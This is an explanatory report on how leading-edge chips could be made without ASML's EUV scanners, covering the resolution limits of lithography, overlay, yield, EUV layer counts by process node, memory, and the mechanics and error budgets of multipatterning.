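# Making leading-edge chips without ASML's EUV scanners: multipatterning, nanoimprint, electron beams and rival EUV programmes

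## How lithography limits the supply of advanced chips

Lithography transfers a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. A machine called a scanner uses light to project a reduced image of the pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto the wafer. For most layers, chipmakers use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). For the finest layers of the most advanced chips, they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV scanners. Its customers want more of them than it expects to deliver in 2027 and 2028, and export controls keep them out of China. Chipmakers and governments therefore have reason to consider alternatives: repeated exposures on older scanners, stamping the pattern, drawing it with electron beams, or a second maker of EUV machines.

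### Printing one layer

To make a layer, the chipmaker deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the whole wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The film is then covered with resist, a coating that becomes easier or harder to dissolve where light strikes it, and the wafer goes into the scanner. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 podcast interview that an EUV scanner exposes a rectangle of 26 by 33 mm, stops, moves to the next rectangle and repeats this dozens of times until copies of the pattern cover the wafer.

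In the next step, development, a solvent washes away the exposed resist and leaves a stencil. (With the less common negative resist, it washes away the unexposed part instead.) A reactive gas or chemical bath then etches the film wherever the stencil is open. At some layers the chipmaker also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Finally, the chipmaker removes the leftover resist and adds the next film. The whole sequence has thousands of steps and can take more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023).

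According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Most are fairly coarse. The small features are at the bottom, in the transistors and the first levels of wiring, and the wires get wider towards the top. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm-generation wafer, of which about 20 need EUV and the other 50 are printed by DUV scanners. A substitute for EUV therefore has to print only a minority of the layers, but it must print each of them correctly because a single bad layer makes the chip unusable.

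### The resolution formula

What makes a layer hard is its pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. Where lines and gaps are equally wide, each is half a pitch across, and the smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. It cannot exceed 1 in air. Immersion DUV scanners hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which has allowed an NA of 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist, corrections to the mask pattern and the angle at which light hits the mask. ASML gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25.

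Diffraction sets the limit. A mask with regular lines splits the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The lens must collect at least two of these beams to reproduce the lines on the wafer. At k1 = 0.25, the two beams just pass through opposite edges of the lens. If the lines are any finer, one beam misses the lens and the resist receives uniform light.

For immersion DUV, the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm, which means a pitch of about 71 nm. In production, chipmakers stay a little above this limit to allow for errors in focus and exposure.

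| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Rated resolution | k1 this implies | Pitch at rated resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 | 76 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 | 26 nm |
| High-aperture (high-NA) EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 | 16 nm |

Real products often use an even looser pitch. The pitches in the first two rows still differ by a factor of about three, so the number of features that fit in a given area differs by a factor of roughly nine.

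This formula leaves immersion DUV almost no room to print finer features in a single exposure. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) describes a machine with the same aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm, already within a nanometre of the limit. The more recent scanner in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* has a resolution of 38 nm, but it aligns layers more accurately and processes 330 wafers per hour, up from 131. To print a finer layer with such a machine, a chipmaker has to use multipatterning, either building the layer from several exposures or adding spacer steps, which use deposited sidewalls to divide a printed pitch.

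High-NA EUV scanners print features 1.7 times smaller than the 0.33-NA machines do. The features shrink in both directions across the wafer, so transistor density rises 2.9 times, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. However, the exposure field is half the size, so the scanner needs about twice as many exposures to cover a wafer.

### Overlay, throughput and yield

Resolution decides whether a machine can print a pattern at all. Three other quantities decide whether anyone can make a business of it.

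Overlay is the error in aligning one printed pattern with those already on the wafer. Patel gives the example of a set of metal lines, a layer of dots that must land on them, and a second set of lines, running crosswise, that must land on the dots. If the dots are misplaced, the circuit breaks or shorts. He puts the tolerable error between layers at about 3 nm. Because the errors of many moving parts add up, most individual parts must hold their position to less than 1 nm. The 2007 immersion machine achieved 4.6 nm when the same scanner printed both layers. The NXT:1980Fi achieves 2.5 nm between different machines, which is harder. *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, by the trade journalist Paul van Gerven, gives 0.9 nm for ASML's main EUV model, the NXE:3800E. Overlay matters even more in multipatterning with several exposures, because a misplaced exposure shifts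 lines relative to their neighbours within a single layer.

Throughput is the number of wafers that a tool processes per hour. Van Gerven gives over 220 for the NXE:3800E, up from 160 for the previous model, and ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives 230. These ratings assume a particular dose, which is the light energy that falls on each unit area of resist. Van Gerven's rating assumes 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and a process that needs a higher dose runs more slowly. Patel assumes only about 75 wafers per hour for an EUV tool, with the tool running 90% of the time. Older machines and higher doses would both lower a real fleet's throughput, but a threefold gap is large, and estimates of how many AI chips the world's EUV scanners can support will differ by the same factor.

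Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model treats fatal defects as specks that fall on the wafer at random and independently of one another. If there are on average D of them per square centimetre, and a die (one chip's piece of the wafer) has area A, the chance that a die escapes them all is

Y = exp(−A × D)

If D is 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone-sized die of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%. A large AI processor can fill nearly the whole exposure field, and at 8 square centimetres its yield is 45%. If a more complicated process doubles D to 0.2, the small die's yield falls only to 82%, but the large die's falls to 20%. A wafer holds about 60 of the large dies, so the chipmaker gets 12 good ones instead of 27, from a wafer that costs more to make.

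The model underestimates yield for two reasons. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more dies than random scatter would, and designers of large processors include spare blocks so that a chip can still be sold with a faulty block switched off. Even so, each extra process step adds another chance of a defect, and large AI dies lose the most yield as a result.

### Why node names mislead

Chipmakers sell each generation of process under a label such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm, called a node. The label once followed the size of real features on the chip, but it no longer measures any of them. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* presents that scanner as a tool for volume production of 2 nm logic, but the finest lines it can resolve are 13 nm wide. Shilov (2023), in *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*, reported that the Japanese company Canon had brought out a machine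 that stamps patterns instead of projecting them, and that its 14 nm lines and metal pitch of about 26 nm qualified it for "5 nm-class" processes.

A node name also doesn't identify the tool used to make the chip. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel can print some layers of its 18A process (the name stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm) on either high-NA or ordinary EUV scanners, with matching yields. Immersion DUV with multipatterning can reach 7 nm, a node that other factories have made with EUV. A headline about a "5 nm chip without EUV" therefore leaves out the figures needed to judge the claim: the pitch, which indicates how dense the chip is, the share of dies that worked, and the number of wafers the factory can make in a month.

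### How one supplier could cap AI computing

In a takeoff, AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise much faster than before. Demand for AI chips could then multiply within a year or two, but the supply of EUV scanners could not grow that fast. Patel calculates that data centres with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, each with 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million passes through a scanner. Memory and the supporting chips bring the total to about 2 million. At 75 wafers per hour and 90% uptime, one scanner completes about 590,000 passes a year, so adding a gigawatt of chips each year requires about three and a half scanners. He expects the world's factories to have around 700 scanners by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for AI. Money is hardly the obstacle, since three and a half scanners cost about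 $1.2 billion and the gigawatt they make possible costs some $50 billion. Buyers could pay several times the current price for scanners and still profit, but each machine has more than 100,000 components, and higher prices would not quickly increase production. A data centre can be built in under a year, while a chip factory takes two or three, and its EUV scanners come from a single company whose suppliers must also expand.

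The 200-gigawatt ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. At the rated 220 wafers per hour, a gigawatt needs little more than one scanner, which raises the ceiling to about 600 gigawatts. Patel left future gains in tool speed out of his calculation for simplicity, and he assumed that ASML would make only slightly more than 100 EUV tools a year by 2030. ASML is now expanding faster than he assumed. It can make at least 80 in 2027 and aims for 30% more in 2028. According to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* (September 2026), it is studying how to exceed 110 in 2028. A month later, its chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still fall short of demand and that some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

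The fleet's growth rate is a more reliable figure than the ceiling. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 scanners are installed and that about 70 more will arrive in 2026. Combined with ASML's plans, these figures imply that the fleet will grow by roughly a quarter each year through 2028. Faster scanners and better chip designs add further gains, but the fleet is growing slowly compared with demand, which doubles in months.

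### What counts as a substitute

Against a shortage of this kind, an alternative to EUV helps in proportion to the number of good transistors it delivers per year. That number is a product of several terms:

good transistors per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die

Wafers per year depend in turn on how many tools exist, how fast and reliably they run, and how many passes each wafer needs. These factors multiply, so one weak factor lowers output however good the others are. At the 7 nm node, for example, one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of DUV patterning, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*. An immersion scanner rated at 330 wafers per hour therefore finishes the equivalent of 80 to 110 such layers per hour, compared with 220 for the EUV machine, not counting any yield lost to the added steps.

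The value of those transistors also depends on yield, power use and delay. Cost per good die roughly doubles when yield halves. Coarser transistors use more electricity for the same computation, so a data centre with a fixed grid connection can do less computation with them. Delay matters because capacity that arrives in 2038 cannot relieve a shortage in 2029.

The finest line a machine can print is a poor guide to how many advanced chips it can produce. Canon's stamping tool roughly matched the resolution of ordinary EUV in 2023, but Shilov still named defects and throughput as its weak points. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial chip production with EUV began only in 2019. It argues that large-scale manufacturing is the milestone to forecast, since a few working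 chips made under controlled conditions provide little evidence about it.

Even ASML, which has experienced customers and a working predecessor to build on, needs years to turn a scanner that can print finer features into one that makes chips in volume, and a newcomer would start with neither advantage. Intel finished assembling the first commercial high-NA scanner in 2024. The first high-volume logic product made with high-NA EUV followed in July 2026, and Intel used the technology only for certain layers of some of its processors. That month the high-NA fleet was available for work 84% of the time, short of ASML's year-end target of 90%, according to van Gerven's *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (2026). The newest model processed 135 wafers per hour in acceptance tests, below the target of 175 given in Bits&Chips' *Intel begins acceptance testing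 of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*.

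## Which chip layers and products need EUV

About 20 layers of a 3 nm-generation chip need EUV, partly because of their fine pitch and partly because of the shape of their patterns. Fine pitch alone does not always make EUV necessary, since DUV scanners still help to make some of the finest lines on the chip.

### From the transistor to the top wiring

Most advanced chips now in use have transistors with fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. Gates, which switch the current on and off, run across the fins. *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) gives a fin pitch of 28 nm and a gate pitch of 51 nm for N5, the 5 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips under contract. The finest pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure is 76 nm. But fins and gates are long, straight, evenly spaced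 lines, which spacer steps can produce from a coarser DUV exposure. TSMC's original 7 nm process, N7, used no EUV, yet its fin pitch was about 33 nm, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026).

Spacer steps leave unbroken lines, which the chipmaker must cut into separate transistors. The cuts are short gaps placed where the circuit design requires them, so they form no regular grid. DUV cannot resolve cuts close together, so the chipmaker must spread them over several masks, whereas one EUV exposure can often print them all. Contacts (the small holes that connect transistors to the first wires) and vias (the holes that connect one level of wiring to the next) pose the same problem.

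The lowest wires are also fine and have irregular patterns. Engineers number the levels of wiring from the bottom, starting with M0. In N5, M0 has a pitch of 28 nm and M2 a pitch of 35 nm. A 0.33-NA EUV scanner is rated for a pitch of 26 nm, so N5's tightest wires were already close to the limit of a single EUV exposure. TSMC needed more than one exposure for some layers in N3B, the first version of its 3 nm process. Patel and Ahmad list the contacts, the first two levels of vias, and M0, M1 and M2 as layers that used EUV multipatterning.

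The wires higher up soon become coarse enough for DUV. According to Ahmad and Wagner, chipmakers design the middle levels of wiring to sit at the limit of a single DUV exposure. They took apart a Huawei phone processor that the Chinese company SMIC made without EUV. Its levels M4 to M11 have pitches of 80 to 148 nm, and its top two have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm. Chipmakers have always used DUV for layers like these. They have also always used it for most of the masks that control where ions enter the silicon, because the openings in those masks usually cover whole groups of transistors.

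A chipmaker can also change the design so that the finest wires need fewer exposures. Intel's 18A process moves the power supply to coarse wiring on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. It uses EUV on metal layers M0 to M4, according to KitGuru, a technology news site. On two of the lowest signal layers, looser pitches and single EUV exposures save as many as 44% of the masks and 42% of the steps, according to Intel (2026).

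Intel 4, Intel's first EUV process, needed 20% fewer masks for a whole chip than its predecessor, Intel 7. Without EUV, it would have needed 30% more than Intel 7, according to TechPowerUp. That is about 60% more than it needed with EUV. Intel 4 still used some DUV spacer patterning at its tightest wiring pitches, according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*.

### EUV layers by node

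Chipmakers rarely publish how many EUV layers they use, so most of the available counts are estimates.

| Process | EUV layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 0 | Disclosed |
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | Disclosed |
| TSMC N6 | up to 5 | Analyst's estimate |
| TSMC N5 | 14–15 | Analyst's estimate; trade press gives a maximum of 14 |
| TSMC N4 | 14–16 | Analyst's estimate |
| TSMC N3B | about 25 | Analysts' estimate |
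| TSMC N3E | 19 | Analysts' estimate |
| TSMC N2 | more than 20 | Analyst's forecast from 2024 |
| Samsung 7 nm and 5 nm | no count available | First EUV use in 2018, rising at 5 nm |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | Press report |
| Samsung 2 nm | high 20s | Press report |
| Samsung 1.4 nm | more than 30 | Press report on a planned process |
| Intel 7 | 0 | Disclosed |
| Intel 4 | no count available | Intel's first EUV process |
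| Intel 18A | no total available | EUV on M0 to M4, according to the trade press |

TSMC first used EUV in N7+, for up to four non-critical layers, as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2019). Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives a maximum of 14 EUV layers for N5 and cites a forecast by ASML's then chief executive that the 3 nm node would use more than 20. The estimates for N6, N4 and N2 come from *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* (2024), a post on the investment blog Silicon Matter. The Samsung figures come from the Korean outlet TheElec, via TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024).

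The figure of 25 EUV layers for N3B is less well supported than its popularity suggests. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* traces it to two analyst firms, China Renaissance and SemiAnalysis. It is also uncertain how TSMC reduced the count to 19 in N3E, the version most customers use. The six kinds of layer Patel and Ahmad name would account for the difference exactly if each lost one exposure, but the TSMC paper they quote mentions only three layers that went from double to single EUV patterning. The counts may also mix layers with exposures, which differ because a double-patterned layer passes through the scanner twice.

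These discrepancies are tolerable when estimating how many scanners the industry needs. The figures for mainstream 3 nm processes cluster around 20 exposures, so an error of two would change the estimate by 10%, far less than the threefold difference between estimates of scanner throughput.

With N3E, TSMC also gave up a little density to save scanner time. It loosened the metal pitches slightly and returned to N5's memory cell, which occupies 0.021 square micrometres, compared with 0.0199 for N3B's. Logic density fell slightly, while speed and power use stayed similar. The TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar, quoted by LaPedus in *The Latest News In Lithography*, nevertheless expects EUV's share of equipment spending to grow for several years, in both logic and memory, after two years of decline.

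Replacing EUV entirely would add dozens of DUV exposures to a leading-edge chip. Silicon Matter estimates that the 14 or 15 EUV layers of N5 replaced 30 to 40 DUV exposures and the 20 to 25 of N3 replaced 50 to 60, or two to three exposures per EUV layer. N3 has 30 to 40 DUV layers on the same estimate, so a version without EUV would need 80 to 100, assuming that DUV could hold the required tolerances at all.

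### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

DRAM, the working memory of computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and uses a transistor to control access. The cells form a regular grid, which suits spacer patterning, and DRAM makers adopted EUV later and more sparingly than logic makers. They call their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. The American company Micron uses Greek letters for the later ones, so its 1-gamma corresponds to 1c.

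Samsung first used EUV in memory in 2020, according to TrendForce. SK hynix followed in 2021 with one EUV layer in its 1a DRAM, then used four at 1b and planned five or more at 1c, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*. TheElec's 2024 report put the count at up to seven layers for Samsung's 1c and five for SK hynix's. Lee (2025) reported that Samsung, struggling with yield, had cut the number of EUV layers by 30% from its plan of two or three years earlier, and quoted a Samsung official on internal regret over the "unreasonable introduction of EUV in DRAM". Micron did not use EUV until 1-gamma, whose first products came out in 2025 and which has one EUV layer, according to Lee.

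The Chinese company CXMT cannot buy EUV scanners. Ahmad and Wagner found its memory in one version of the same Huawei phone and judged its G4 process roughly equal to other makers' 1z. That places CXMT about three generations behind the leaders. Micron reached 1b without EUV, so the lack of EUV cannot explain the whole gap.

An AI accelerator depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies joined by vertical connections. Stacking needs no EUV, so whether HBM needs it depends on the generation of DRAM in the stack. Samsung uses the 1c generation for HBM4, the newest type in production, and SK hynix plans to use it for HBM4E in 2027, according to TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026). Micron, however, builds its HBM3E and its first HBM4 on 1-beta, the last generation it made without EUV. CXMT has reportedly begun limited production of HBM3E. HBM for current accelerators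 can therefore be made without EUV, although Silicon Matter reports that using EUV eliminates more than 100 of some 700 to 750 process steps.

Memory still takes up a great deal of EUV capacity because AI data centres need so much memory. Of the 2 million EUV passes that Patel counts for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, 1.1 million go to the 3 nm wafers. The 6,000 wafers at 5 nm, with 14 EUV layers each, take fewer than 100,000. That leaves about 800,000 for the 170,000 DRAM wafers, or just under five per wafer, which fits the counts for SK hynix. On these figures, memory uses about 40% of the EUV passes needed for an AI data centre's chips, even though it could be made with far fewer.

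That flexibility may not last. According to van Gerven (2024), in *ASML Investor Day takeaways*, ASML expects DRAM to use an average of 7 to 10 EUV exposures in 2030, up from 5 in 2025, or fewer if makers adopt high-NA scanners. Samsung and SK hynix both aim to use high-NA EUV in DRAM production by 2028. Patel, Koch and Wong (2025), in *Intel 18A Details & Cost, Future of DRAM 4F2 vs 3D*, expect today's cell layout to reach its limit at 1d, the generation after 1c. The next layout, 4F2, stands the transistor upright beneath the capacitor and packs the cells more densely, so it needs EUV. They expect DRAM makers to use 4F2 for a few generations and then turn to 3D DRAM, which stacks the cells in layers and doesn't depend on advanced lithography. Chinese companies therefore have a strong reason to develop 3D DRAM early.

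### Why flash storage needs no EUV

NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, is already built in three dimensions. Manufacturers deposit hundreds of alternating films and etch deep, narrow holes through the whole stack. A memory cell forms wherever a hole passes through a control layer, so a single lithography step defines the positions of cells on hundreds of levels. The holes are around 100 nm wide, which DUV can pattern, and they have to stay about that wide because each must hold several concentric films.

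Manufacturers increase the storage capacity of 3D NAND flash chips mainly by adding layers, which makes deposition and etching harder but barely changes what the scanner has to print. In April 2026, SK hynix was producing chips with 321 layers and Samsung chips with 286, while Kioxia and Sandisk were increasing production of a 332-layer design, according to *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026).

### The parts of an AI server

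A current AI server contains chips from many kinds of factory, and several important parts need no EUV.

| Part | Usual process | EUV in current versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | 5 nm or 3 nm class | Yes, about 14 to 25 layers |
| DRAM dies in the HBM stacks | 1b, 1c or Micron's 1-beta | Usually a few layers, none for 1-beta |
| Base die under each HBM stack | From older processes to 4 nm | Only in the finer versions |
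| Silicon interposer joining the dies | Coarse wiring, usually without transistors | No |
| Central processor | 5 nm or 3 nm class | Yes |
| Main memory | Recent DRAM | Often, a few layers |
| Switch and network chips | 5 nm class or finer in the newest models | Yes |
| Flash storage | 3D NAND | No |
| Power-supply chips | Mature processes with large transistors | No |

The interposer is a piece of silicon that carries wiring between the accelerator and its memory. Its wires are much coarser than those inside a processor, so DUV is sufficient. Power chips handle high currents and voltages, so small transistors are unsuitable for them.

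The current central processor and network chips need EUV, but earlier data centres used 7 nm versions of both. The 7 nm versions would use more power or carry less traffic than the current chips. The accelerator is the hardest part to replace because it does most of the computation and uses much of the electricity.

### What the A100 achieved without EUV

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, shows what an accelerator can do without EUV. TSMC makes its processor die on N7, which doesn't use EUV, and its original memory also came from DRAM generations made without it. Meta trained the largest of its first Llama language models on 2,048 A100s in about three weeks.

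Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, is made with EUV on a later process in TSMC's 5 nm family. The table compares the two on 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), without the shortcuts that skip zeros in the data. The power figures cover the whole module, including memory.

| | A100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit teraflops | 312 | about 2,250 | 7.2 |
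| Power | 400 W | 1,000 W | 2.5 |
| Area of processor silicon | 826 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 1.9 |
| Teraflops per watt | 0.78 | 2.25 | 2.9 |
| Teraflops per mm² | 0.38 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

Only part of this gap comes from the manufacturing process. According to Patel and Ahmad's figures, TSMC promised 30% lower power for N5 than for N7 at the same speed, and N4P, a refinement of N5 close to the B200's process, saved another 22%. Together, these savings cut power to about 55% of N7's, so the process alone allows about 1.8 times as much work per watt. TSMC announced a 1.84-times gain in logic density from N7 to N5, but Patel and Ahmad put the real gain nearer 1.52 times. A later shrink reduced the area by another 6%, bringing the total density gain to between 1.6 and 2.0 times.

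The rest of the improvement came from better design. If all of it carried over, a new 7 nm accelerator might deliver a little more than half of the B200's arithmetic per watt and per square millimetre. This is a rough upper estimate, because on-chip memory and the circuits that connect to other chips shrink less than logic does. Newer chips are also faster than the B200. Patel gives about 5,000 teraflops at 16 bits for Rubin, which TSMC makes at 3 nm.

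Patel argues that arithmetic speed alone understates the disadvantage of chips made on coarser processes. Large AI models run on many accelerators at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, around one terabyte per second between neighbouring chips, and roughly 100 gigabytes per second between racks. A coarser process puts less computation on each chip, so more of the data has to cross the slower links. His main example only partly supports this argument. When serving two large Chinese models at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, Blackwell outperforms Hopper, the previous generation, by about 20 times. EUV cannot explain that difference because both generations use the same class of process, and Patel attributes much of it to networking. A designer could bring some of those improvements to a 7 nm chip, but Patel thinks not all of them would carry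 over.

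## How multipatterning prints lines finer than the scanner can

TSMC made the A100's processor without EUV by using multipatterning for the finest layers. Dense wiring usually combines both forms of multipatterning, using spacer steps to multiply the lines and repeated exposures to cut them.

### Repeated exposure and etching

The simplest scheme, litho-etch-litho-etch, repeats the ordinary cycle of exposure and etching with a different mask each time. Down to the 28 nm node, one mask per layer was enough. From 20 nm onwards, some layers were too dense for a single mask, so chipmakers began splitting those layers' shapes across two or more masks, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*.

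To make lines at a 40 nm pitch, for example, the chipmaker first prints every second line, at a pitch of 80 nm. It etches these lines into a hard mask, a tough film under the resist, to preserve them. Then it coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the missing lines in the gaps.

The same method works for the holes of contacts and vias. Ai, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EPE contribution analysis method of multiple patterning lithography*, simulated the lowest via layer of a 7 nm process. The holes can be as little as 42 nm apart, but two holes less than 110 nm apart cannot share a mask, so the layer needs four masks. Software assigns each hole to a mask, much as a mapmaker colours a map so that neighbouring countries differ. For each mask, the chipmaker then goes through the same routine:

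1. Coat the wafer with an organic film, a thin inorganic film and resist.
2. Expose and develop the resist, and etch the holes into the film below.
3. Deposit a thin layer on the walls of the holes to narrow them, in many cases to about 20 nm.
4. Etch the narrowed holes into a hard mask deeper down and strip off the films above it.

After four rounds the hard mask contains every hole, and the chipmaker can etch the whole pattern into the insulator beneath.

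### Multiplying lines with spacers

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) doubles the number of lines printed in a single exposure, and self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) doubles it twice. The example below uses SAQP to reduce a printed pitch of 128 nm to 32 nm. Ahmad and Wagner inferred that SMIC's newest process uses this sequence for its transistor fins.

1. **Print the core.** An immersion scanner prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm, well above its limit of 76 nm. The chipmaker etches them into a sacrificial film, leaving core lines (also known as mandrels) 48 nm wide with gaps of 80 nm.
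2. **Coat its sides.** A deposited film, 16 nm thick, covers the tops and sides of the core lines and the floor between them. An etch that works straight downwards clears the tops and the floor, so that only a thin wall, the spacer, remains on each side of every line.
3. **Remove the core.** A different etch dissolves the core but not the spacers. Each core line has now become two lines, 16 nm wide and 48 nm apart, and the pitch is 64 nm. SADP stops here.
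4. **Repeat.** The chipmaker etches this pattern into a second sacrificial film, which gives new core lines 16 nm wide. It coats their sides with another 16 nm film, etches that film downwards and removes the new core. The lines and gaps are now all 16 nm wide, and the pitch is 32 nm.
5. **Transfer the pattern.** A last etch copies the lines into a hard mask.

The scanner has printed nothing narrower than 48 nm. The thickness of the second film sets the width of the final lines, and deposition tools can control film thickness to within a nanometre. The new lines also form directly against the old ones, which avoids the overlay error that can occur in litho-etch-litho-etch, where a second exposure has to line up with the first. Spacer steps are much cheaper than another round of lithography, according to an analysis on the industry site SemiWiki, and chipmakers now prefer them when they need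 less than half the printed pitch.

### Cutting the lines

A circuit needs wires of many lengths, so even SADP requires a second mask. Abercrombie, of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, describes a mandrel mask for the core lines and a block mask for where the wires must end.

In 2017 the Belgian research centre imec worked through the process for a wiring layer with a pitch of 32 nm. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* explains that metal fills the trenches between the spacer lines. To interrupt a wire, the chipmaker places a small block across its trench before etching, and metal later fills the trench only on either side of the block. With immersion DUV, the blocks of this layer need three masks, each with its own exposure and etch. Imec instead used a single EUV exposure to produce carbon pillars 65 nm tall across the trenches. The designed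 gaps between the ends of the wires were 21 nm.

A block that is slightly too long or out of place can narrow the next wire. Chipmakers can reduce this risk by making alternate lines from different materials, so that the etch for one leaves the other intact. But each material then needs its own set of cut masks. According to SemiWiki, Chinese researchers extending DUV to the 5 nm node have considered using six masks for one layer.

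### Why the wires run straight

A spacer follows the outline of its core at a constant distance. If the designer bends a core line, the lines formed beside it bend too, so no wire can turn, widen or shift independently of its neighbours. Sharp corners also come out rounded, which disrupts the spacing of the lines around them.

Designers therefore run all the wires in a dense layer in one direction, with those on M1 and M3 perpendicular to those on M0 and M2. To turn a corner, a connection must pass through a via to another layer, which takes up space and adds resistance. *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node* (Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues, 2015) contrasts these one-dimensional layouts with the two-dimensional ones that a single EUV exposure allows.

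Spacer patterning also fills the layer with lines whether or not the circuit needs them. The unused pieces, called dummy metal, slow signals in nearby wires and raise power consumption, according to imec's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications* (2019).

The straight-line rule has exceptions. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, by the lithography blogger chentfred, describes a way to make C-shaped wires with three masks. The arms of the inner C must be at least 3.5 metal pitches apart, and the corners of the printed core must not be too round. A designer could use such shapes in a few places but still couldn't draw wires freely.

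### How small errors add up

Spacers avoid one kind of overlay error but introduce pitch walking, an uneven spacing of the final lines. More and Hegde, in *Unraveling DRAM SAQP Process Complexity With Monte Carlo Virtual Fabrication*, give formulas for the three kinds of gap that SAQP leaves:

gap A = first spacer thickness

gap B = core width − 2 × second spacer thickness

gap C = printed pitch − core width − 2 × first spacer thickness − 2 × second spacer thickness

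In the example above, all three gaps are 16 nm wide. If the core comes out 2 nm too wide, gap B grows to 18 nm and gap C shrinks to 14 nm. If both spacers are also 1 nm too thick, the three gaps become 17, 16 and 10 nm. The 7 nm difference between the widest and narrowest gaps is the pitch walking. Gap C changes most because each of these errors narrows it.

The core must therefore be far more uniform than its size suggests. For SAQP at the 7 nm node, Semiconductor Digest gives a requirement of 0.5 nm at three standard deviations (3 sigma), a range that covers 99.7% of cases if the errors follow a bell curve. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a trial that reduced a printed pitch of 90 nm to a fin pitch of 22.5 nm. Pitch walking averaged 0.5 nm, with a 3 sigma variation of 0.8 nm. The edges of the fins were harder to control.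 The fins were fairly even in width but wavered from side to side.

Results like these are harder to maintain when several parts of the process drift at once. More and Hegde, who work for the equipment maker Lam Research, simulated DRAM lines 15 nm wide and allowed up to 7.5 nm of pitch walking. Even after they tightened the assumed variations, only 84% of the trials passed. Lines began to merge when pitch walking reached 6.6 nm, even if their edges were fairly smooth, or when edge roughness reached 1.5 nm, even if the spacing was nearly even. The 84% depends on the variations they assumed, so it is not a chip yield, but it does show how little variation the process can tolerate. *Co-optimization of exposure dose and etch process for SAQP pitch walk control* predicts that chipmakers will tune exposure and etching together to get the best spacing.

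Edge placement error, the distance between where an edge lies and where the designer put it, is the error that finally matters to the circuit. It combines overlay, pitch walking, errors in width and random roughness. Independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the four-mask via layer that Ai and colleagues simulated, the space between neighbouring holes varied by about 4.5 nm (3 sigma) with perfect overlay. When each mask could also shift by 4 nm, the variation rose to 7.2 nm, which matches the rule for one error of 4.5 nm and two of 4 nm.

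In *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*, Mack and Adel (2023) calculated how far such errors could shift a cut before more than one in a million cuts failed to sever their lines. Their lines are 14 nm wide at a pitch of 28 nm, and the cut is 28 nm across. A perfectly centred cut extends 7 nm past the line on both sides and stops 7 nm short of each neighbour. If the random part of the misalignment has a standard deviation of 0.8 nm, the permitted range of overlay is 3.5 nm wide. At 1.0 nm it shrinks to 2 nm, and at 1.2 nm to 0.5 nm.

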